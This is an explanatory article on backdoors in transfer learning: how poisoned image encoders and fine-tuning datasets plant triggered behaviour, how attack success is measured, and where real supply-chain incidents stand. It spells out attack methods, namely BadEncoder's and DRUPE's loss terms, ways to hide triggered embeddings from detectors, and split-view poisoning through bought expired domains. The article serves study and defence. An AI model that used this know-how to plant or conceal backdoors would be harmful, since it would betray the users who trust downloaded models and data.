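# Backdoors in pre-trained encoders and fine-tuning datasets: how they pass through transfer learning, and how to train a clean model anyway

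## Transfer learning, backdoors and how they are measured

Transfer learning is the practice of adapting a model already trained on a large body of data to a narrower task. For example, a hospital that wants software to find tumours in tissue slides seldom has enough images or computing power to train an image model from scratch. Instead, it downloads a public model that someone else trained on ordinary photographs and continues the training on its own labelled slides. This greatly reduces the data and computation it needs, but the hospital did not see the public model being trained or, in many cases, the slides being collected and labelled, so it has to trust the people who did that work. Anyone who tampered with the model or the slides may have left a backdoor, which is a behaviour chosen by the attacker that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger.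 On other inputs the finished model works as it should, so ordinary testing gives no reason for suspicion.

### Encoder and head

An image classifier built by transfer learning has two parts. The encoder g turns an input x into a vector of features, called its embedding. The classification head f, which consists of the last few layers, turns the embedding into a probability for each class. The whole classifier is f(g(x)), and its predicted label F(x) is the class with the highest probability. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which a provider first trains g on a large collection of unlabelled images (pre-training), and a user then attaches a new head and trains it on a smaller labelled dataset (fine-tuning). Anything that belongs to the user's own task is commonly called "downstream". The head receives only the embedding, so it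 cannot correct an encoder that gives an image an embedding close to those of the wrong class.

Pictures without labels can train an encoder because the training task supplies its own answers. In contrastive learning the task is to recognise two altered copies of one image as belonging together. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced a version called SimCLR, which makes two copies of every image in a batch of N by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The encoder and a small extra network turn each copy i into a vector zᵢ. For every pair (i, j) that comes from one image, training lowers the loss

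ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) ÷ Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

where sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors, τ is a constant that scales the similarities, and the sum runs over every copy k in the batch except i itself. The loss falls as the two copies of one image move together and the 2(N − 1) copies of other images move away. Chen and colleagues then threw the extra network away and kept the encoder. With the encoder frozen, a simple linear classifier on top of it reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. That matched a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, that had learned from labels throughout.

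### Adapting the encoder to a task

In head-only fine-tuning, the user trains the head and leaves the encoder's weights as the provider shipped them. Full fine-tuning updates the weights of both. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes the encoder's behaviour while training far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. It keeps a weight matrix W fixed, adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices, and trains only B and A. If W is 1,000 × 1,000 and the thin matrices share an inner dimension of 8, the user trains 16,000 parameters instead of a million. In one LoRA run on a small image network, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, trained 291,554 of 11,465,516 parameters, or 2.54%.

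A user's hardware often determines how much of a pre-trained network they can fine-tune. Zhang and colleagues consider a user whose device lacks the memory to compute gradients for the whole network, and who can therefore train only the last few layers. A backdoor in the encoder then survives downstream training because the weights that carry it never change. Fine-tuning the whole network on clean data may overwrite the backdoor, but is not guaranteed to.

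### What separates a backdoor from other attacks

Let T be the function that puts the trigger into an input, and let t be the target class, the label that the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive. With a successful backdoor, F(x) is still correct for ordinary inputs, and F(T(x)) = t for most inputs x, whatever their true class. The trigger can be an everyday object rather than a patch of odd pixels. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, mentions in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning a study in which sunglasses and earrings set off backdoors in face recognition systems.

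An adversarial example can look much like a backdoor attack from the outside, because in both cases somebody alters an input and the model gives the wrong answer. But an adversarial example involves no tampering with training. The attacker takes a finished model and looks for a change to the input that happens to mislead it. NIST cites the case of attackers who got past a commercial detector of phishing pages with simple cropping, masking and blurring. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training data and test data, because the attacker plants the association during training and presents the trigger later. This description is slightly too narrow for transfer learning. An attacker who edits an encoder's weights directly may never touch the user's training data, and NIST itself lists control of the model as a separate attacker capability.

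In practice, the way to test whether a backdoor makes a model fail on altered inputs is to present the same inputs to a comparable model that nobody tampered with. If that model also fails, at least part of the alteration's effect doesn't depend on a backdoor. The distinction can be unclear when an attack optimises its trigger before poisoning the encoder. Jin and colleagues do this using several simulated copies of the user's model, fine-tuned on clean data, so some of the trigger's effect may not depend on the poisoning.

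Other forms of poisoning tamper with training but use no trigger. Availability poisoning aims to make the model worse overall. In an early example that NIST describes, researchers trained a spam filter on spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate messages. NIST considers such damage usually detectable because it shows up in the standard performance figures. Targeted poisoning changes the model's predictions for a few inputs that the attacker chose in advance. A backdoor can affect more inputs, since the attacker can add the trigger to almost any of them, yet it barely changes the standard figures.

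### Accuracy, attack success rate and flip rate

Two numbers therefore describe a backdoored model, one for each condition. Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. With y for the true label of x:

ACC = (inputs with F(x) = y) ÷ (all test inputs)

The attack success rate (ASR) is meant to be the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's outcome, but researchers do not all compute it in the same way. The conventional formula, which Jin and colleagues give first, takes in the entire test set:

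ordinary ASR = (inputs with F(T(x)) = t) ÷ (all test inputs)

This includes inputs that belong to the target class anyway. When the model labels a triggered picture of a truck as a truck, and "truck" is the target, the formula records a success for the attacker. Zhang and colleagues remove that flaw by leaving out the target class:

ASR without the target class = (inputs with y ≠ t and F(T(x)) = t) ÷ (inputs with y ≠ t)

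Ordinary mistakes remain in this version. Some inputs from other classes receive the target label even without the trigger, because no classifier is perfect. The flip rate, which Jin and colleagues report beside the ordinary ASR, admits to its numerator only inputs that the trigger actually moved:

flip rate = (inputs with y ≠ t, F(x) ≠ t and F(T(x)) = t) ÷ (inputs with y ≠ t)

An example with invented counts shows the difference. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 photographs of parcels, 500 intact and 500 damaged, and an attacker wants damaged parcels to pass as intact. Without the trigger, the model correctly labels 480 of the intact parcels and 450 of the damaged ones, so ACC is 93%. It mislabels the other 50 damaged parcels as intact through ordinary error. The table compares two models that both give these results without the trigger. One has no backdoor, and the trigger changes nothing;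 the other has a backdoor that works on some of the damaged parcels.

| | No backdoor | Partly working backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Intact parcels labelled "intact" with the trigger | 480 of 500 | 490 of 500 |
| Damaged parcels labelled "intact" with the trigger | 50 of 500 | 200 of 500 |
| Damaged parcels that the trigger moved to "intact" | 0 | 155 |
| Ordinary ASR | 53% | 69% |
| ASR without the target class | 10% | 40% |
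| Flip rate | 0% | 31% |

The ordinary ASR is 53% even for a trigger that has no effect. This floor is the share of test inputs to which the model gives the target label anyway, so it varies with the class balance and the model's usual errors. The flip rate has a floor of zero here, but its ceiling is below 100%. The 50 damaged parcels that the model already classified as intact cannot flip but still count in the denominator, so even a perfect backdoor would score 450 out of 500, or 90%. The flip rate therefore somewhat understates the attack when the model is inaccurate.

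If a paper reports the share of target predictions before the trigger is added, a reader can subtract this floor from the share afterwards. Jin and colleagues report it for their own attack on a house-number classifier, with the digit 2 as the target. The model labelled 15.83% of the images as a 2 before the trigger was added and 54.10% after, a net increase of 38.27 percentage points. The flip rate was 45.22%, which is higher mainly because it is calculated only over images of other digits, while the net increase is calculated over all images.

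### Two classes and a misleading 57%

The floor is highest when there are few classes, and the medical dataset Camelyon17 is an example of how misleading it can be. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) includes a version of the dataset for testing how models perform on unfamiliar data. It contains about 450,000 small patches of lymph-node tissue from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The classifier decides whether the centre of a patch contains any tumour. Koh and colleagues balanced the data so that half the patches in each split show tumour.

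Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on patches from three of the hospitals and tested it on a fourth. Their target class was "no tumour", because a missed diagnosis can delay treatment. The attacks they compared included Latent Backdoor, an older method that relies on part of the encoder staying frozen. After fine-tuning, the model had a clean accuracy of 83.34%. Latent Backdoor scored 57.02% by the ordinary ASR and 1.89% by the flip rate.

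The ordinary ASR of 57.02% could arise without a working backdoor. If half the patches show no tumour, a trigger with no effect already yields about 50%, and a classifier that favours "no tumour" could account for the other seven points. For example, a model that labels 90.4% of the healthy patches and 23.7% of the tumour patches "no tumour" has an accuracy of about 83% and, under a trigger that does nothing, an ordinary ASR of about 57%. Jin and colleagues do not report those two rates, which are calculated here by assuming evenly balanced classes. They show only that a lopsided but untampered classifier could produce the same accuracy and ASR. The 95% confidence interval across five runs, 9.18 points on either side of the mean, also includes 50%. Measured by the flip rate, the trigger moved fewer than two tumour patches in a hundred to "no tumour".

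The strongest attack in the same comparison, which Jin and colleagues designed themselves, still scored 71.81% by the stricter measure, the flip rate, compared with 91.94% by the ordinary ASR.

Ordinary ASR also distorts comparisons between datasets. On UC Merced, a set of aerial photographs with 21 classes, Latent Backdoor had an ordinary ASR of 5.43% and a flip rate of 0.14% with the same network. The attack barely works on either tissue or aerial scenes, but its ordinary ASR is ten times higher on tissue, mostly because the floor is about one half for tissue and about one in twenty-one for aerial scenes.

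Even the 50% floor on Camelyon17 results from balancing the classes. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) reports that approximately 95% of the patches in a whole slide contain no tumour. If patches were drawn at random from such slides, an accurate classifier with no backdoor would have an ordinary ASR of around 95% for the target "no tumour", whatever the trigger.

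## Who can poison what: the encoder, the dataset or both

To plant a backdoor through transfer learning, an attacker needs access to the encoder, the user's dataset or both. Zhang and colleagues group attackers by this access. In every case, they assume that the attacker does not know how the user will train the classifier or whether the user will attempt a defence. The attacker has no influence on the training beyond supplying the encoder, data or both.

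### The four poisoning cases

In encoder poisoning, the attacker may be a dishonest provider who plants the backdoor before releasing the encoder, or a re-uploader who fine-tunes a backdoor into someone else's clean encoder and publishes it on a hub such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload models and datasets. An attacker can also slip poisoned images into the data that an honest provider uses for pre-training. None of these attackers controls the user's dataset, so they have to target a concept that they expect to appear in somebody's downstream task. A backdoor that targets trucks is of little use against a hospital whose classifier has no truck class.

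Direct access to the encoder's weights seems to make an attack much stronger. Zhang and colleagues tested encoders from five published attacks, with clean fine-tuning data and no defence. BadEncoder and DRUPE, which write the backdoor into the weights, had attack success rates between 80% and nearly 100%. CTRL, SSLBackdoor and CorruptEncoder, which poison the pre-training data, ranged from 7% to 58%. The two groups were tested on partly different datasets, so only the broad gap between them is informative.

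In dataset poisoning, the attacker contaminates the data that the user collects for fine-tuning. The attacker may guess that the user relies on transfer learning, but the attacker does not know the encoder's architecture or weights. The encoder and most of the training examples are clean. In their main tests, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 20% of the examples in the target class.

Same-trigger poisoning, also called adaptive poisoning, requires a single dishonest supplier who puts the same trigger into both the encoder and the dataset. An example is a vendor that sells a hospital an encoder together with labelled slides. If the user cleans only the data, the encoder still responds to the trigger, and if the user cleans only the encoder, the classifier can relearn the trigger from the data.

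It is less clear how much the second source adds to the attack's strength. On ImageNet-10, a small subset of ImageNet, SSLBackdoor's ASR was 36% through the encoder alone and over 87% when the trigger was also in the fine-tuning data. CorruptEncoder's rose from 58% to over 92%. However, BadNets, a simple attack that stamps a patch on training images and changes their labels, reached 92.85% on the same dataset with a clean encoder, so the poisoned data may account for most of the rise. Separating the two contributions would require testing each encoder attack's trigger in the dataset alone.

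Finally, two attackers may act independently, one poisoning the encoder and the other the dataset, with different triggers. Both backdoors can end up in the same classifier. When Zhang and colleagues combined CorruptEncoder with Blended, a dataset attack that mixes a pattern into the whole image, the encoder's trigger succeeded 57% of the time and the dataset's trigger 27%. With SIG, another dataset attack, the rates were 54% for the encoder's trigger and 62% for the dataset's. The encoder attack's success rate dropped only slightly in these two pairings, but it fell to about 35% alongside BadNets. Zhang and colleagues conclude that encoder poisoning is consistently more potent than dataset poisoning, but their results include several exceptions, including the SIG pairing.

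| Who attacks | What the attacker poisons | What the attacker lacks | What the user can still rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest provider or re-uploader | The encoder's weights | Control of the user's data | The fine-tuning data |
| Someone who contaminates pre-training data | The encoder, through the images it learns from | Control of the weights and of the user's data | The fine-tuning data |
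| Supplier of fine-tuning data | Part of the user's dataset | Knowledge of the encoder | The encoder and most of the examples |
| One supplier of both | Encoder and dataset, with one trigger | Knowledge of how the user will train | Most of the examples |
| Two independent attackers | Encoder and dataset, with different triggers | Knowledge of each other and of the user's training | Most of the examples |

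The last column lists what is actually clean. The user does not know which row applies, so they cannot simply trust the part the attacker left alone.

The table leaves out attacks through the user's training software. NIST lists control of source code as a separate capability, and notes that an attacker can use it to plant a backdoor when the user outsources training. Architectural backdoors alter the structure of the network. For language models, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds two more points of entry. An attacker can publish a poisoned adapter, a small file of extra weights (such as LoRA produces), for others to merge into their models. An attacker can also upload poisoned data to a company's fine-tuning service without seeing the model's weights.

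### The defender's three constraints

Zhang and colleagues assume that the user has no data beyond the suspect dataset, doesn't know which source is poisoned, and has too little computing power to train the whole encoder. The user can still freely inspect and modify the encoder and the dataset, and can take a long time to do so.

The assumption that the user has no extra data is realistic for someone who buys labelled images or scrapes them from the web. Providers rarely share their pre-training data, and buying a "clean" set means trusting another supplier. A hospital that can scan and label a few hundred slides itself is in a better position. But clean examples are of limited help when the user trains only the head. Zhang and colleagues tested two detectors of poisoned data, Confusion Training and ASSET, with 1,000 clean images each. Confusion Training found none of the poisoned images,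 while ASSET found 32% of those poisoned by the BadNets attack and 23% of those poisoned by the Blended attack.

Repairing a finished head with clean data also worked poorly. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, a repair method called FT-SAM reduced accuracy from around 80% for the undefended classifiers to around 20%, using a clean subset one tenth the size of the dataset. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a new head, starting from a clean subset of the same size and gradually adding examples. The new head reached 78.65% accuracy, with an ASR of 4.13% for BadNets. Clean data therefore seem more useful as a starting point for training a new head than for repairing a poisoned one.

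Almost no user knows the source of a backdoor, because a good one leaves clean accuracy intact. To test how much knowing the source would help, Zhang and colleagues tried a method that prunes a network's channels, the feature detectors within each layer, according to how strongly they could react to a change in the input. They pruned the encoder, the head or both, depending on where the backdoor was. No pruning threshold combined high accuracy with a low attack success rate. But they tested only one repair method, and a user who knew the source could more simply replace it. The user could download an encoder from an unrelated publisher if only the encoder was poisoned, or collect the data again if only the data was.

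More computing power would help mainly against dataset poisoning. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an entire network on a poisoned version of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the poisoned and clean images formed separate groups in the network's features. When they trained only the head, the groups overlapped, leaving little separation for the detectors that rely on it.

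Zhang and colleagues mostly used a ResNet18 encoder with about 11 million parameters, and their experiments do not show that the computing constraint applies to it. Training all of it with Adam, a common optimiser, means storing the weights, their gradients and two running averages, which take roughly 180 MB at four bytes per number. The network's intermediate results take up more, but a user can reduce that by processing fewer images at a time. Their defence needed up to 5,312 MB of memory and about 18 minutes, so a device that can run it can probably train the whole ResNet18 too. An encoder with a billion parameters would need 16 GB before any intermediate results, which is too much for many laptops.

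Renting a larger machine would remove this constraint, unless the data are too sensitive to send off-site. All three constraints are therefore most likely to apply at once to a small organisation that adapts a large encoder to confidential data and relies on outsiders to collect or label those data. A user who faces only one or two of them has options that Zhang and colleagues deliberately exclude.

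### Buying a place in the training data

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that contaminating somebody else's pre-training data could be cheap, even though the attacker has to know in advance which pictures the provider will use. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures afresh. Some of the domains expire after the maintainer compiles the list, and whoever buys one can serve different pictures to everyone who downloads the dataset later, although the captions stay fixed. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, and calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

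On the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000 in total. Labelled face datasets, which a user might choose for fine-tuning, had the same weakness. To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought some of the domains and logged the requests, without serving any poisoned images. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned.

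They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. After they replaced 1,000 images, a model trained on the data misclassified a chosen picture as intended in 60% of cases. This shows that an attacker could buy enough access to change what a model learns. Because the attack was targeted poisoning with no trigger, it doesn't show that a backdoor would have worked equally well.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already done this. In CC3M, a smaller dataset whose original images they still had, they found one domain that had changed owners and whose images had changed suspiciously, but the new owner was only serving advertisements. They found no such domain in LAION-400M.

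After Carlini and colleagues alerted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets adopted the recommended integrity checks, and the most popular download tool gained support for them. These checks use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the original file that no longer matches if anyone alters the image. But three large datasets that appeared in 2023, after the first version of the paper, still came without hashes. Strict checks also reject images that have only been resized, because harmless changes alter the fingerprint too. By August 2022, about 183 million images in LAION-400M, or roughly 45%, differed noticeably from the originals, and a strict check would discard them all.

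### What has happened on public hubs

The documented attacks on model hubs mostly involve malicious code in the file that holds the weights. Opening a file in some formats can run a program. Ali (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Report*, describes two files of LoRA weights on Hugging Face that, when loaded in May 2026, ran commands that searched the computer for sensitive files and contacted outside servers. The hub had flagged the files as unsafe, but anyone could still download them. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes models that opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider can control the machine. Earlier, l33tdawg (2024), in *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, reported that the security firm JFrog had found roughly 100 uploads with hidden actions, most of them apparently harmless proofs of concept.

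None of these is a backdoor in the weights. The 2024 headline uses "backdoor" in its older computer-security sense, a hidden way into a device. The malicious code runs when the user loads the file, whatever inputs the model later receives, and the weights may be normal. Saving the weights in a format that stores only numbers removes the code, but it would not remove a backdoor in the weights, which consists of those numbers.

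Mislabelled data without a trigger do not create a backdoor, because the mistakes they cause also appear on ordinary inputs. NIST describes clean-label backdoors, in which the attacker adds a trigger to training images but leaves their labels correct, so checking the labels cannot rule out a backdoor. Li and colleagues also reserve "backdoor" for behaviour that depends on a trigger when they discuss language models. If fine-tuning makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests in general, they call this safety alignment drift.

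NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The cases it documents are Gmail's spam filter, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within a day in 2016. All three systems kept learning from what outsiders sent them after release. None involved a triggered backdoor in a downloaded model.

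The researcher Katie Paxton-Fear planted such a backdoor in an open-weight model for under $100, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026). Verma and Patel's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, written for the security vendor Trend Micro, warns of backdoored models and refers to "real-world incidents" on Hugging Face and GitHub, but its summary names none. None of these sources documents an attacker using a triggered backdoor in released weights against real users.

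This is weak evidence that it has never happened. A scanner can detect a program inside a weight file, but a backdoor in the weights may be detectable only by someone who knows the trigger. Attackers may also have had little reason to bother, since code that runs when the file is loaded gives them immediate control of the user's machine.

To protect training data, NIST recommends access controls, data sanitisation, and records that establish where the data came from and that nobody has altered them. Similarly, comparing an encoder's hash with that of the original publisher's file would reveal whether a re-uploader had altered it. This check would not detect a backdoor that the publisher planted before release or introduced unknowingly by training on poisoned images. NIST calls designing models that withstand this sort of supply-chain poisoning a critical open problem.

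## How a backdoor is planted in an encoder

Pre-training an encoder on images alone uses no labels, so an attacker can't flip them as they could in a labelled dataset, and the head that will assign labels does not exist yet. The attacker can only influence where the encoder places triggered images in the embedding space. If they land in a region that the user's head later assigns to the target class, the classifier has a backdoor. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) points out that this can happen even when the user trains on clean data.

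### A definition

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, give the attacker one goal for ordinary inputs and another for triggered inputs. They also measure how often the trigger succeeds against a classifier built on an untouched encoder. Their goals and this baseline lead to a definition. Let g be a clean encoder and g′ the suspect one, and suppose that a user trains a head on each with the same clean data. Then g′ has a backdoor for that task, with trigger T and target class t, if

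- the classifier built on g′ is about as accurate on ordinary inputs as the classifier built on g,
- the classifier built on g′ assigns most triggered inputs T(x) to t, whatever x shows, and
- the classifier built on g does not.

The definition must include a task because an encoder produces no labels. If a hospital builds a tumour classifier on an encoder whose backdoor targets trucks, slides with the trigger may tend to receive one label, but the attacker did not choose which. When the attacker poisons the pre-training data, there may be no clean encoder g for comparison. A tester would then have to train one on the same data with the poisoned images removed.

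### BadEncoder and the reference image

The BadEncoder attack needs a clean encoder, a set of unlabelled images and a reference input r, which is an ordinary picture of the target class. Jia and colleagues found theirs on the internet. They copy the clean encoder g and train the copy g′ to lower the loss

L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

L₀ = −(average of sim(g′(T(x)), g′(r)) over the unlabelled images x)

L₁ = −sim(g′(r), g(r))

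L₂ = −(average of sim(g′(x), g(x)) over the unlabelled images x)

Here sim is again the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third terms. Lowering L₀ moves triggered images towards the reference. L₁ keeps the reference where the clean encoder put it, and L₂ does the same for ordinary images.

An invented example in two dimensions shows why the attacker needs all three terms. Suppose the clean encoder maps a reference picture of a truck to the embedding (1, 0) and a picture of a cat to (0, 1). Adding the trigger to the cat picture moves its embedding only slightly, to about (0.10, 0.99). The table compares four encoders, with both weights set to 1.

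| What the encoder does | Similarity of triggered cat and truck | Similarity of truck before and after | Similarity of cat before and after | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves everything unchanged | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −2.10 |
| Gives every image the truck's embedding | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −2.00 |
| Moves the truck to the triggered cat | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | −2.10 |
| Moves only the triggered cat, to about (0.95, 0.31) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −2.95 |

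If an encoder gives every image the same embedding, the triggered cat matches the truck exactly, but no head can tell trucks from cats. Moving the truck's embedding to the triggered cat's doesn't help the attacker either, because the head would probably label both pictures "cat". Only the last encoder has a much lower loss than the unchanged one.

Jia and colleagues tested the attack with each term removed in turn. They pre-trained the encoder on CIFAR-10 and used STL-10, another set of small photographs in ten classes, as the downstream task. With all three terms, the classifier labelled 99.73% of triggered images as trucks, compared with 10.38% for a clean encoder, and accuracy stayed at about 76%. This is the ordinary ASR, so with ten balanced classes it would be about 10% even without an attack. Without L₀ the ASR was 9.48%, so the trigger had no useful effect. Without L₁ it was 59.15%.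 Without L₂ it fell to 9.09% and accuracy dropped to 50.08%. Jia and colleagues attribute the low ASR without L₂ to the damaged classifier, which no longer recognised the reference itself.

The choice of reference matters for the same reason. Jia and colleagues tried three truck photographs, but the classifier classified only the first as a truck. The first gave an ASR of 99.73%, and the others gave 11.64% and 0.23%. A trigger with no effect would score about 10% from the real trucks in the test set, so the trigger that scored 0.23% must have moved nearly all of those trucks out of the truck class. That backdoor still worked, but it sent images to whatever class the head had assigned to the third photograph. Using all three references at once restored the ASR to 99.24%.

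The attacker does not need the provider's pre-training images. When Jia and colleagues used photographs of food as the unlabelled set, the ASR was still 98.15% on STL-10 and 93.27% on the traffic signs of GTSRB, though it was only 84.80% on the house numbers of SVHN. They also planted backdoors for all three tasks in a single encoder, with a different trigger for each, and the ASR was at least 93.35% on every task.

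A backdoor in an encoder can also affect users who train no head. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, has an image encoder and a text encoder, so a user can classify a picture by comparing its embedding with those of short captions, one for each class. With a backdoor in CLIP's image encoder, the ASR in this setting was between 99.82% and 100% on the three tasks. Accuracy on STL-10 fell from 94.60% to 92.80%. The attacker especially needs to preserve the embeddings of ordinary images here, because the captions' embeddings are fixed and cannot adapt to changes in the image encoder.

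### How DRUPE hides triggered images

BadEncoder makes the encoder map triggered images to a small region away from the clean ones. *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* (Tao et al., 2024) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.99 between triggered images, compared with 0.27 between clean ones. The distance between the triggered and clean distributions was 0.1073, over 14 times the distance between two random samples of clean images. A defender can look for either sign without knowing the target class. The paper's own attack, DRUPE, adds terms to the loss that reduce both the similarity between triggered images and their distance from clean ones.

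To bring triggered images inside the clean distribution, Tao and colleagues use the sliced Wasserstein distance, d. It projects both sets of embeddings onto randomly chosen lines, measures how far apart the two sets lie along each line, and combines the results. Lowering d alone has an unwanted side effect, since the encoder can do it by squeezing the clean embeddings together. Tao and colleagues therefore divide by σ, the spread of the clean embeddings:

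L_diff = d ÷ σ

Suppose d is 0.10 and σ is 1. If training halves every embedding, d becomes 0.05 and σ becomes 0.5, so the ratio is still 0.10 and the loss does not improve. To lower the loss, training has to shrink the gap d relative to σ, the spread of the clean images.

The second change spreads out the embeddings of the triggered images. The attacker makes many altered copies of each reference picture by cropping it and changing its colours. The clean encoder's embeddings of these copies roughly show how much of the space the target class occupies. During training, each triggered image's embedding moves towards that of the nearest copy, while other loss terms push triggered images away from one another and keep copies of different references apart. The triggered images don't need to share a single point because the head classifies a whole region as the target class.

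Tao and colleagues report that DRUPE has a tenfold smaller distance from the clean distribution, a threefold lower similarity between triggered images and a comparable attack success rate (ASR). Tests by Zhang and colleagues suggest that the concealment makes the attack less effective. They trained heads on clean data, using the encoders published by the DRUPE and BadEncoder teams. DRUPE's ASR was lower than BadEncoder's in all six combinations of pre-training and downstream dataset, by between 0.8 and 18.4 percentage points. But DRUPE is harder to detect. One detector had an accuracy of only 4% on classifiers built on DRUPE encoders, and an improved version reached 60%, according to *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025).

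In *DSBA* (2026), a dishonest provider uses triggers that differ from image to image, so a defender has no single pattern to search for. *FIDA* (2026) extends backdoor attacks to self-supervised encoders for faces.

### Poisoning the images an encoder learns from

An attacker who can only contribute images to the pre-training data has much less control. In the threat model of *DEFUSE* (2026), a defence for encoders, this attacker knows nothing about the training except that it is self-supervised. The attacker cannot add a term such as L₀ to the loss, so the provider's own loss has to create the association.

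In contrastive learning, that loss brings two altered copies of the same image together. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes SSLBackdoor, an attack that pastes a patch on pictures from one category. Cropping and colour changes may make the object look different in the two copies, but the patch hardly changes. The paper therefore suggests that the encoder learns to detect the patch because this is an easy way to match the copies. Since the patch appears only on pictures from the target category, the encoder learns to associate it with that category's features. A head trained later on clean pictures learns to map those features to the target class, so adding the patch to other pictures can cause them to be classified as the target. The paper predicts that training methods that do not match altered copies will resist the attack, such as RotNet, which trains a network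 to predict how far a picture has been rotated.

The CTRL attack, from *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2023), relies on the same matching of copies and needs to poison only a tiny fraction of the training data. Its trigger is a faint change spread over the whole image, so cropping does not remove it.

A faint trigger can also fail because contrastive training teaches the encoder to ignore blurring and changes of colour. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that invisible triggers designed for labelled training worked less well on self-supervised encoders. They traced this to an overlap between triggered images and the altered copies that training produces. The encoder learns to ignore a trigger that resembles a slight change of colour, for example. They therefore optimised a trigger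 to differ from the usual alterations while remaining hard to see, and found it effective on five datasets and six training algorithms.

CorruptEncoder makes the link between the trigger and the target class more direct. Each poisoned image contains an object from the target class and the trigger elsewhere. Random cropping sometimes produces one copy with only the object and another with only the trigger, and the loss then pulls their embeddings together. If a crop had a 30% chance of showing only the object and a 20% chance of showing only the trigger, two independent crops would form such a pair 2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 12% of the time.

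*Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) optimises the layout of the poisoned image to make such pairs more likely. Its attack raised the ASR by 1.2% to 45.9% over earlier data-poisoning attacks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The paper also introduces a defence that removed the backdoor by preventing the trigger and the object from occurring together in this way. This is good evidence that the pairing causes the backdoor, at least in this attack.

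Captions give the attacker something close to a label. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) credits Carlini and Terzis with first showing that poisoned data can plant a backdoor through contrastive learning. In Tao and colleagues' attack on image-text models, the attacker adds the trigger to pictures and pairs them with a caption that names the target. Training then moves triggered pictures towards the embedding of that text. Tao and colleagues say that poisoning 0.01% of the data is enough for a high attack success rate. An attacker could have gained control of that share of LAION-400M by buying $60 worth of expired domains. However, the buyer could replace only the pictures, not the captions, so the attack would be limited to entries whose captions already suit the target.

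### Why poisoned images have a weaker effect

The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results without a defense, by attack and downstream dataset. The ASR excludes images from the target class.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Downstream dataset | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | Weights | CIFAR-10, STL-10, GTSRB, SVHN | 97.56–99.63% |
| DRUPE | Weights | CIFAR-10, STL-10, GTSRB, SVHN | 80.49–98.10% |
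| CorruptEncoder | Pre-training images | ImageNet-10 | 58.46% |
| SSLBackdoor | Pre-training images | ImageNet-10 | 36.48% |
| CTRL | Pre-training images | CIFAR-10 | 44.90% |
| CTRL | Pre-training images | STL-10 | 9.88% |
| CTRL | Pre-training images | GTSRB | 6.54% |

CTRL and BadEncoder were tested on three of the same downstream datasets, although their encoders learned from different images. BadEncoder's ASR was about 99% on all three, so easier test data cannot explain the gap between them. Ordinary classification mistakes could account for part of CTRL's two lowest scores. The STL-10 classifier was only 52.15% accurate, so if its errors fell evenly on the nine wrong classes, a trigger with no effect would still have an ASR of about 5%. On GTSRB, with 43 classes and an accuracy of 66.78%, the corresponding figure is below 1%. CTRL's 6.54% on GTSRB may therefore be a clearer sign of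 a backdoor than its higher score of 9.88% on STL-10. The rate without the trigger would settle this, but Zhang and colleagues do not report it.

The test conditions also favoured the data-poisoning attacks. CTRL's downstream dataset was the same as its pre-training dataset, and for SSLBackdoor and CorruptEncoder it was a subset that included the target class. Zhang and colleagues explain that these attacks target a category in the pre-training data and work only on downstream tasks that share it. BadEncoder can target a class that never appears in the pre-training images, such as a traffic sign when the encoder was trained on images of animals and vehicles. The comparison between SSLBackdoor and CorruptEncoder is less reliable because CorruptEncoder's designers supplied the encoders for both.

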